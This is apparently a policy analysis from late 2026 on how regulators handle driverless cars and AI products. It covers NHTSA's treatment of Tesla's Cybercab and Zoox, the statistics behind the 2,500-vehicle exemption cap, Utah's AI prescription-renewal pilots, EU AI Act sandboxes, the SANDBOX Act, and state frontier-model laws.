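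Once all these changes are final, a company could certify a car like the Cybercab without an exemption. But they may come too late for the cars Tesla is building now. The wiper proposal would apply to vehicles built 180 days or more after NHTSA publishes the final rule. At full capacity, Tesla's factory could build about 60,000 Cybercabs in that time, and the old wording would apply to all of them unless NHTSA let manufacturers use the new rule early. The brake rule was still a proposal in the summer, when NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days. By July, the agency had announced only that it intended to propose changes to the rules for mirrors and turn signals.

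Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the current rules will survive or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. The second bet looks good, because NHTSA investigated Zoox's certificate for more than two years and never ruled on it. At that pace, the new standards could take effect before NHTSA rules on the Cybercab, and few officials would want to order a recall to install pedals that the law no longer required in new cars.

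Standards for the driving itself are further away. In July, NHTSA announced A2SCEND, a three-year consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering body SAE. Standards that depend on its full results could not appear before mid-2029. The law also requires standards to be objective, which is easy for brakes, because anyone can measure a car's stopping distance, but harder for driving, which involves judgment in situations that no test track can fully cover.

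In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary federal review programme for companies that make or operate automated vehicles, the law firm Crowell (2026) reported. The programme might have helped in the meantime.

### What NHTSA gets from each company

| | Zoox, with an exemption | Tesla, certifying for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | 2,500 in any 12 months | No limit |
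| Before deployment | NHTSA finds the car at least as safe overall as a compliant one, after public comment | No federal review |
| Where and when the cars run | NHTSA sets limits by letter | Tesla decides, subject to state law |
| Sales to the public | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Regular reports | Monthly, including disengagements and lane departures | None beyond the crash reports that all such companies owe |
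| Software | Zoox discloses major releases | No routine disclosure |
| Stopping the service | NHTSA can suspend the authorization at its discretion | NHTSA must establish a violation or a defect, or the government must go to court |

The Special Order narrows this gap a little. NHTSA asked Tesla for its operating areas, conditions and expansion plans, much the same information that Zoox supplies as a condition of its exemption. But Tesla has to provide it only once, and NHTSA cannot use the order to limit what the company does next.

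Without monthly reports, NHTSA depends more heavily on crash reports, and Tesla has a poor record of filing them. One of several federal investigations of the company concerns its apparent failure to report crashes promptly, according to Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*.

NHTSA's power over defects covers the Cybercab, whatever happens to the car's certificate. In September a member of the public sent the agency three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. On 9 October the agency opened a review to decide whether to investigate, recorded in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The review covers both the Cybercab and the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla with a steering wheel, because the allegation concerns the software rather than the Cybercab's lack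 of pedals.

That overlap is the best point in Tesla's favour. The company had run robotaxis with conventional controls in Austin for more than a year before the Cybercab arrived, and it needed no exemption for them. Self-certification is the normal route, and NHTSA audits only the certificates it doubts. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with the agency for years about its plans. If the Cybercab's only fault is that it lacks equipment its regulator considers pointless, a cap of 2,500 vehicles is a heavy restriction to attach to an exemption.

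But Tesla decided the question itself while the rule was still in force, and NHTSA responded that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes the new ones. If NHTSA accepts that the brake and mirror rules do not apply to a car without a driver, Zoox could also certify its next robotaxis on that interpretation and build as many as it liked, without needing an authorization that the agency could suspend.

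## The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year: what a cap protects and what it can prove

The cap that Tesla avoids by certifying its own cars is much older than driverless vehicles. Congress first let NHTSA grant exemptions in 1968, but only companies that made 500 or fewer vehicles a year could apply, and only on grounds of hardship. In 1972 it opened the process to larger manufacturers and added the three bases that do not depend on hardship. It limited each exemption on those bases to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period.

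The statute does not explain the number, but its wording suggests that the cap was meant to leave room for field trials. Two of the three bases for exemption refer to "development or field evaluation", and 2,500 cars are enough for a trial. They are also too few to affect national road safety much if the trial goes badly, since Americans were buying more than ten million new cars a year when Congress set the cap in 1972. Engineers can test most unusual equipment in a laboratory or on a track before the car goes on sale, so Congress had no reason then to ask how far 2,500 cars would have to drive to show that a computer drives as well as a person.

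### The 2017 bills

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have let NHTSA exempt up to 25,000 of a manufacturer's vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second, and 100,000 in each of the third and fourth. A Senate bill, the AV START Act, proposed lower limits of 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000. A Senate committee approved it that October, but the full Senate never voted on it, and both bills expired when that Congress ended.

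Both bills raised the cap in stages on a fixed schedule. Unless NHTSA intervened, a company could have doubled its allowance in the second year regardless of how well its cars had driven in the first.

### Which 2026 bill contained the 90,000

According to a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), exemption reform is in H.R. 7389, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, and the safety case is in H.R. 7390, a new SELF DRIVE Act. Both bills were introduced on 5 February 2026.

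On 10 February, a subcommittee forwarded a version of H.R. 7389, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 8 of that version would have raised the annual cap from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000 and allowed exemptions of up to five years. A single exemption could then have covered 450,000 vehicles over its full term, compared with 5,000 today. The section would have required NHTSA to issue guidance within a year on how a manufacturer could demonstrate equivalent safety, for example through performance-based or risk-based assessments, but it did not require a safety case.

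Section 8 also contained the one-year deadline for decisions. If NHTSA missed it, the application would count as approved, unless the agency had explained in writing during that year what the application lacked. Together with the higher cap, this was risky. A company that applied as soon as the bill became law could have won default approval for 90,000 vehicles a year at about the time NHTSA's guidance on proving their safety was due. The section did not specify what terms would apply to those vehicles.

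The new SELF DRIVE Act left the cap unchanged, both in a January discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and in the version introduced in February, which Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces. But the cap would not have applied to many robotaxis, because they would no longer have needed an exemption. Under the bill, no safety standard could require manual controls meant only for a human driver in a vehicle built to drive itself, as long as passengers could order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out.

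In return, every ADS manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case showing that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe where the system can operate and what criteria the company used to judge it. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it before the vehicles went on sale. Companies would also have to report their mileage every quarter, which would let NHTSA calculate crash rates for the whole industry.

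### What happened to the provision

The House Energy and Commerce Committee seems to have dropped the 90,000 figure. Its replacement text of 19 May, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), has no section on exemptions in its table of contents. Two days later the committee approved the amended bill by 48 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The law firm Holland & Knight found no major provisions on automated vehicles in the approved bill (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

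Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) was already out of date when it was published in June. It still listed the one-year deadline among the bill's contents, although that deadline had been in the same section as the 90,000 figure. Holland & Knight's headline is misleading for a different reason. Only a committee, not the full House, had approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill whose provisions on automated vehicles concern trucks and buses.

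The SELF DRIVE Act passed the subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Democrats objected that it would override state safety rules too early. By June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill, though committee leaders hoped to add it to the final transport package. The Senate's commerce committee was reportedly drafting its own bill.

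House leaders planned to combine H.R. 7389 with the BUILD America 250 Act, but in July they postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Existing highway programmes were due to expire on 30 September, and a Senate chair was considering extending them until 11 December in a stopgap spending measure (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*).

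After the Democrats won the House in November, campaigners asked them to abandon the transport bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transport committee, replied that he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). His reply does little to make a higher cap more likely, because the committee responsible for car safety had already approved a text that appears to leave out the increase. The cap was still 2,500 in early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

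### The case for more vehicles and the case against

Developers object to the cap mainly because of cost. A company has to design a vehicle, equip a factory and build a support operation before it carries its first passenger, and it can spread that expense over only 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap also has little to do with how well a car drives, since fleets that need no exemption, such as Waymo's current one, can grow freely.

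They also argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, supports this. It modelled what would happen if regulators allowed automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over the long term. But to use this finding against the cap, somebody first has to establish that the cars are 10 percent safer, and detecting so small a difference in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving.

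Safety groups reply that a larger cap would put unproven vehicles on the road before any standard covers their driving. Wilson reported a similar complaint from critics of the transport bill, who said it would allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles. Software makes this concern more serious because, unlike human drivers, every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same program, so a flaw in an update could reach 90,000 cars overnight.

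Developers say they need larger fleets to prove that their cars are safe, while safety groups want proof before the fleets grow. We can calculate how much evidence a fleet of 2,500 can provide.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability p of a death. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. A high value of p makes a clean record unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any value that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left, the 95 percent upper bound, satisfies

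(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, also for RAND. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to bring the upper bound down to that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

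Newer death rates barely change the number of miles required. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025, which would require 250 million and 283 million miles, respectively.

A robotaxi is on the road for many more hours than a private car, so 50,000 miles a year is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a fleet that stayed at 2,500 robotaxis would drive 125 million miles a year and take 2.2 years to reach 275 million. The cap limits how many vehicles a company adds each year, though, so the fleet can grow in the second year. A company that added its full allowance at the start of each year, as Zoox could with its 5,000 vehicles over two years, would reach 275 million miles in about 19 months. If it added them at an even pace, it would take just over two years.

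Even then, the company would need a record with no deaths, which it probably would not have. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance of none, and one five times as safe about 55 percent. One death would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million. An excellent fleet could therefore fail this test by bad luck, so failing would not show that a fleet was dangerous.

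### What injuries can show

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they give useful evidence much sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, close to the current rate of about 75. They also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its own rate to within 20 percent, which requires about 96 events. The table assumes that a fleet's true rate is close to the human rate and that every car is on the road from the first day.

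| What the fleet would establish | Miles needed | 2,500 cars | 90,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human, with no injuries | 3.9 million | 11 days | 8 hours |
| Injury rate to within 20 percent | 125 million | 1 year | 10 days |
| Death rate no worse than human, with no deaths | 275 million | 2.2 years | 22 days |
| Death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 70 years | 2 years |

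A year of driving is thus enough to measure a capped fleet's injury rate fairly well. Human drivers would cause about 96 injuries over the same 125 million miles. If a robotaxi fleet had 20, chance could not reasonably explain the difference.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. A difference that large over that many miles is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people in the places where they drive.

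The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires, but the rule applies only when there have been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting this death fully against Waymo is harsh, since the national rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. Even one death in 270 million miles puts the upper bound at about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

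A fleet with 82 percent fewer injuries may also have roughly 82 percent fewer deaths, because preventing both depends on seeing hazards early and keeping to safe speeds. But software can also fail in rare, severe ways that an injury count would not show. When the Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, that counted as one injury, just as a sprained wrist would. NHTSA therefore needs to examine individual crashes as well as rates.

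The arithmetic also assumes that the risk per mile stays the same. A new software release or a move from quiet streets to motorways can change it, so earlier miles may be weak evidence of the current risk. Because risk also depends on the road, the human rate used for comparison should come from the same kinds of roads. The national average includes drunk drivers on rural highways at night, so even a robotaxi that isn't especially safe should do better than that in a city centre.

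### What a small fleet protects

A capped fleet is more useful for detecting a very dangerous driver than for proving that a driver is safe. If 2,500 cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, we would expect 1.4 deaths in a year, with only a 5 percent chance of four or more, so four deaths would be a reasonable trigger for halting the fleet. Cars five times as deadly as human drivers would reach that trigger within a year 91 percent of the time, but cars twice as deadly would reach it only 29 percent of the time.

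Developers are right that a larger fleet would find these problems sooner. At a given risk per mile, driving 275 million miles also leads to the same expected number of deaths whether 2,500 cars do it or 90,000. Seen this way, the cap delays the evidence without making the test safer.

The cap does reduce the harm done while the regulator works out what is happening. Suppose a fleet is twice as deadly as human drivers and NHTSA takes six months to recognise this and stop the fleet. In that time, 2,500 cars would drive about 63 million miles and cause less than one extra death. A fleet of 90,000 would drive 2.25 billion miles and cause about 25. Six months is optimistic, given that NHTSA investigated Zoox's certificate for more than two years.

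The right size for a fleet therefore depends on how fast the regulator can react. NHTSA required Zoox to file monthly reports and to be able to stop its whole fleet. These conditions make a larger fleet less dangerous than it would have been in 1972, when the agency had to rely on owners bringing their cars in for repair, but they do not justify jumping straight to 90,000.

The cap also protects against events that no past record can predict, such as a cyberattack or a bad update that affects every car on the same day. Even billions of good miles would not rule out these failures, because they violate the assumption that each mile is an independent trial. With a smaller fleet, fewer cars can fail at once. This protection is incomplete, because each company can apply for its own exemption and the statute sets no limit on the total.

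### Raising the cap in stages

A cap that rose as the evidence grew would be better than a fixed cap of either 2,500 or 90,000 vehicles. Regulators could use data on injuries to decide on the first increase and data on deaths to decide on a later one.

A company might begin with 2,500 cars. After 125 million miles, NHTSA would compare their injury rate with that of human drivers on similar roads and review every serious crash. If the fleet were clearly safer, the company could expand to 10,000 cars, which would drive 500 million miles in a year. If there were no more than one death in that distance, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would fall just below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the company would pass. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have about a 70 percent chance of passing, while one only as safe as human drivers would have about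 a 3 percent chance. A company that did not pass could keep running its 10,000 cars to add miles, unless the crashes gave NHTSA a reason to stop it.

NHTSA would have to set the thresholds and the dates of its reviews in advance. If it checked every month and let the company expand after the first good result, a mediocre fleet would have many chances to pass by luck. NHTSA would also need a rule for software updates. If the count of miles restarted after every release, the company could never accumulate enough, but after a major change in how the cars drive, it should have to show that its earlier miles are still relevant.

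NHTSA can already use an Operational Authorization to hold a company below 2,500 vehicles until its record justifies more, much as it held Zoox's demonstration fleet to 50 vehicles until the company had supplied its first data. It cannot allow more than 2,500 without Congress. The SELF DRIVE Act would give NHTSA more flexibility with test fleets, letting it authorise limited paid service and set separate limits on vehicles, mileage, revenue or duration for each place. A mileage limit is especially useful because a car exposes people to risk and produces evidence only when it is driven.

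## Temporary waivers already offered to AI developers: Utah, the European Union and the SANDBOX Act

Utah already gives AI developers staged permission of this kind. Since January 2026, a company's AI system has been renewing prescriptions there, and doctors must check every decision until the system has built up a record. The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm may try a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, and Senator Ted Cruz has proposed one for US federal rules.

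### Utah's agreements

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax particular state rules for one company's product. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies in any sector can apply if current Utah law gives their product no good way to reach the market. The law may be unclear about the product or may forbid it outright.

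Utah's eligibility rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-303*, requires an applicant to have the expertise and money to meet its obligations, and a plan to monitor and reduce the known risks. The possible benefits to consumers must be substantial enough that they may outweigh those risks. The rule sets no maximum number of users, but a test's scale, scope and duration must suit its risks, and in practice each agreement sets its own limits.

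An agreement can last 12 months and be extended once by up to 12 more, for a maximum of two years, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-72-305*. Boyd gave Fierce Healthcare a range of one to three years, which does not match that text.

Some agreements only soften the penalty for breaking a rule. In December 2024, Utah signed one with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. If the app has a conversation that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

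### An AI system that renews prescriptions

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a health technology start-up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

Utah normally treats authorising a prescription without a licence as unlawful conduct. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule when Doctronic's system renews prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules and promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system issued.

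The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The company limited it to 191 common drugs and left out injectables. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the original list included the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, and a missed symptom could be serious with either.

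A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Doctors' supervision loosens in three phases. A similar pilot began in September 2026 with another company, Nolla Health, whose system writes first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages of the Nolla Health pilot.

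| What doctors do | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Review a sample afterwards | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review Doctronic's first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than the agreement's 250 patients.

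The rule of three implies that the true rate of seriously wrong renewals could still be as high as 1.2 percent even if none of the first 250 patients received one. If there were no such errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the rate could still be as high as 0.24 percent, or about one in 400. That error rate may be acceptable for an allergy tablet, but it is not very reassuring for a blood thinner.

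Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline, whereas NHTSA gave Zoox one business day to report an injury.

No event automatically suspends the pilot, but either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum for any of them. It also doesn't require approval for new versions of the software, so Doctronic could pass the early checks with one version and treat later patients with another.

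Patients keep their right to sue, but courts have barely considered such claims. Mello has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

### What the first months showed

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment, because a doctor has to check for side effects and decide whether the drug still works.

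The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They were also free to overrule the board, which only advises them. That approval was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it does not support the later phases, when patients will get their medicine before any doctor reviews the case.

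Results from the first five months came out in May. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The system referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals too cautious.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. This count is generous, since the second review could only raise the percentage.

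A bigger weakness in the data is that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and they judged each one on the information the system had gathered. If the system had failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would probably not have known. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if its doctors questioned some of the patients themselves.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled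 most of those measurements for later phases.

Officials have adjusted the pilot as they learned more. They removed one drug, tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and changed the terms and conditions to clarify liability, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board. NHTSA now gets this kind of flexibility from its Operational Authorizations.

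The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it began. The agreement's 12-month term started at signing, so it expired in late October 2026 unless the state extended it.

### The argument over the pilot

State officials hope that AI renewals will cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve rural doctors. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, the pilot addresses only part of that difficulty, because some patients cannot afford the drug.

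John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the licensing board in June to press for strong safeguards. Neither objection rules out a trial, and a trial in which a doctor checks every case is a sensible way to test them.

Mello's worry about "scope creep" is harder to answer. She expects that approval of one narrow use will quickly lead to much wider ones. Nolla's pilot started only about eight months after Doctronic's, and Utah had around 40 more proposals to evaluate. Nolla's pilot is itself cautious, since it excludes oral drugs and severe acne. But if Utah approves new pilots faster than the old ones produce results, it will lose much of the benefit of testing in stages.

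A state can also waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device, which could need permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the agency could change its mind, and Utah could not stop it from intervening.

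### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Articles 57 to 60 give companies two ways to test a system before putting it on the market.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to take part in at least one sandbox. A company and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time, and the authority supervises the work and advises on how to meet the Act's requirements. Article 58 ties the time limit to the project's complexity and scale, allows extensions, and generally makes access free for small firms. Under Article 59, a company may reuse personal data collected for another purpose if its system serves certain public interests, such as health, and the company isolates the data and deletes it afterwards.

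The authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the AI Act. It is still liable for any damage its experiment does to other people.

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The main conditions are:

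- The company submits a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test may last six months, and the company may extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants normally give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
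- The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The company reports serious incidents, and must fix the problem at once or stop the test.

Article 60 also leaves the company liable for harm, and it does not include the sandbox's protection from fines.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, moved the deadline for the national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. If a country opens its sandbox at the deadline, a company will have four months there before the first of these duties begin, and protection from fines for breaching them will have no effect until then.

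Small companies have the most to gain. They get free advice from the authority that will later enforce the law, and a final report they can use as evidence of compliance. Regulators see new systems early. But the sandbox does not waive the Act's requirements the way Utah waives its licensing rule, so a large company with its own lawyers may see little reason to join. An authority that has spent a year advising a company may also find it awkward to rule against the product later.

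Britain's financial regulator has run a sandbox since 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after joining, relative to firms that had not joined. This supports the claim that sandboxes help young companies by reducing uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the companies' customers were any safer.

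### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify a federal rule so that it could test an AI product or offer it temporarily. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The programme would end after 12 years.

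OSTP would send each application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would generally have 90 days to respond, and if it missed the deadline, it would be presumed to have no objection.

Approval by silence would spare companies long waits like GM's, but an understaffed agency could then waive a safety rule by falling behind on its work. The EU's rule on silence is less dangerous because the tests it permits are short, usually need consent, and must have reversible results. The SANDBOX Act would need similar limits to make approval by silence tolerable.

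OSTP director Michael Kratsios argued that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The chip designer Arm made a similar argument. Cruz added that the United States has to compete with China.

Lawfare gives examples of rules that business groups and think tanks want relaxed. The Chamber of Commerce cited the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, which is hard to meet with a model that nobody fully understands. The Foundation for American Innovation cited transport rules that assume a human operator, the same problem that led Nuro and Zoox to seek exemptions from NHTSA. A driverless van doesn't need mirrors, but people still need to know why a bank refused them credit, even if it used AI to decide.

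Opponents wrote in a letter published by the writers' union WGA that ten years is far longer than any pilot could need. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform objected that a White House office could grant almost unlimited exemptions to individual businesses with little oversight.

The complaint about duration is weaker, since car makers can also renew their exemptions without limit. Goodwin's point about who decides is more serious. NHTSA must find that an exempted vehicle meets a test of safety, and must publish its reasons. Under Cruz's bill, the White House could grant a waiver without any finding by the responsible agency.

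Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. In August 2026, civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from another bill, the CLARITY Act on digital assets, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). The Center for American Progress was still campaigning against Cruz's bill in late September. The SANDBOX Act was not law in early December, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

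### Whether a frontier model could qualify

These schemes mostly permit particular uses of AI. Utah could limit Doctronic to a list of drugs and have doctors check its answers because renewing a prescription is a well-defined task. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses, since people use the same model to write software, plan experiments and ask for medical advice.

Utah can also offer an agreement only where there is a state rule to relax, and it has no special rules for releasing a frontier model. A 2026 bill would have required frontier developers to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to KSL's *The trust factor*. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company could still seek an agreement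 for a product built on a frontier model, but the agreement would cover only the product.

The EU's law explicitly distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it, and Articles 57 to 60 apply to systems. A chatbot for benefit claims could enter a sandbox, but the model behind it would still be subject to the European Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment provides for a sandbox at EU level. The Commission originally proposed it for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a frontier developer could use it to test a product but not to get its model approved.

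Cruz's bill comes closest to covering a model itself. Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025) quotes a draft that would allow waivers for "artificial intelligence development methods" as well as for products and services. That could include how a company trains a frontier model, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Even so, a waiver can only remove a rule that exists, and the SANDBOX Act would not create any safety requirements for frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills in December 2026 that would create such requirements. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. If Congress passed both acts, developers might be able to ask the White House to waive parts of the approval process, so Congress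 would have to decide whether to rule that out.

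## What a frontier developer must do before release

As of December 2026, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act covers them too. These laws make developers publish safety plans, assess risks and report serious incidents, but none requires an official to approve a model before its release.

### State laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the replacement "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach.

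The table shows what the largest developers must do. The state penalties and revenue thresholds come from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

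| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
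| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results | A summary of the training data |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
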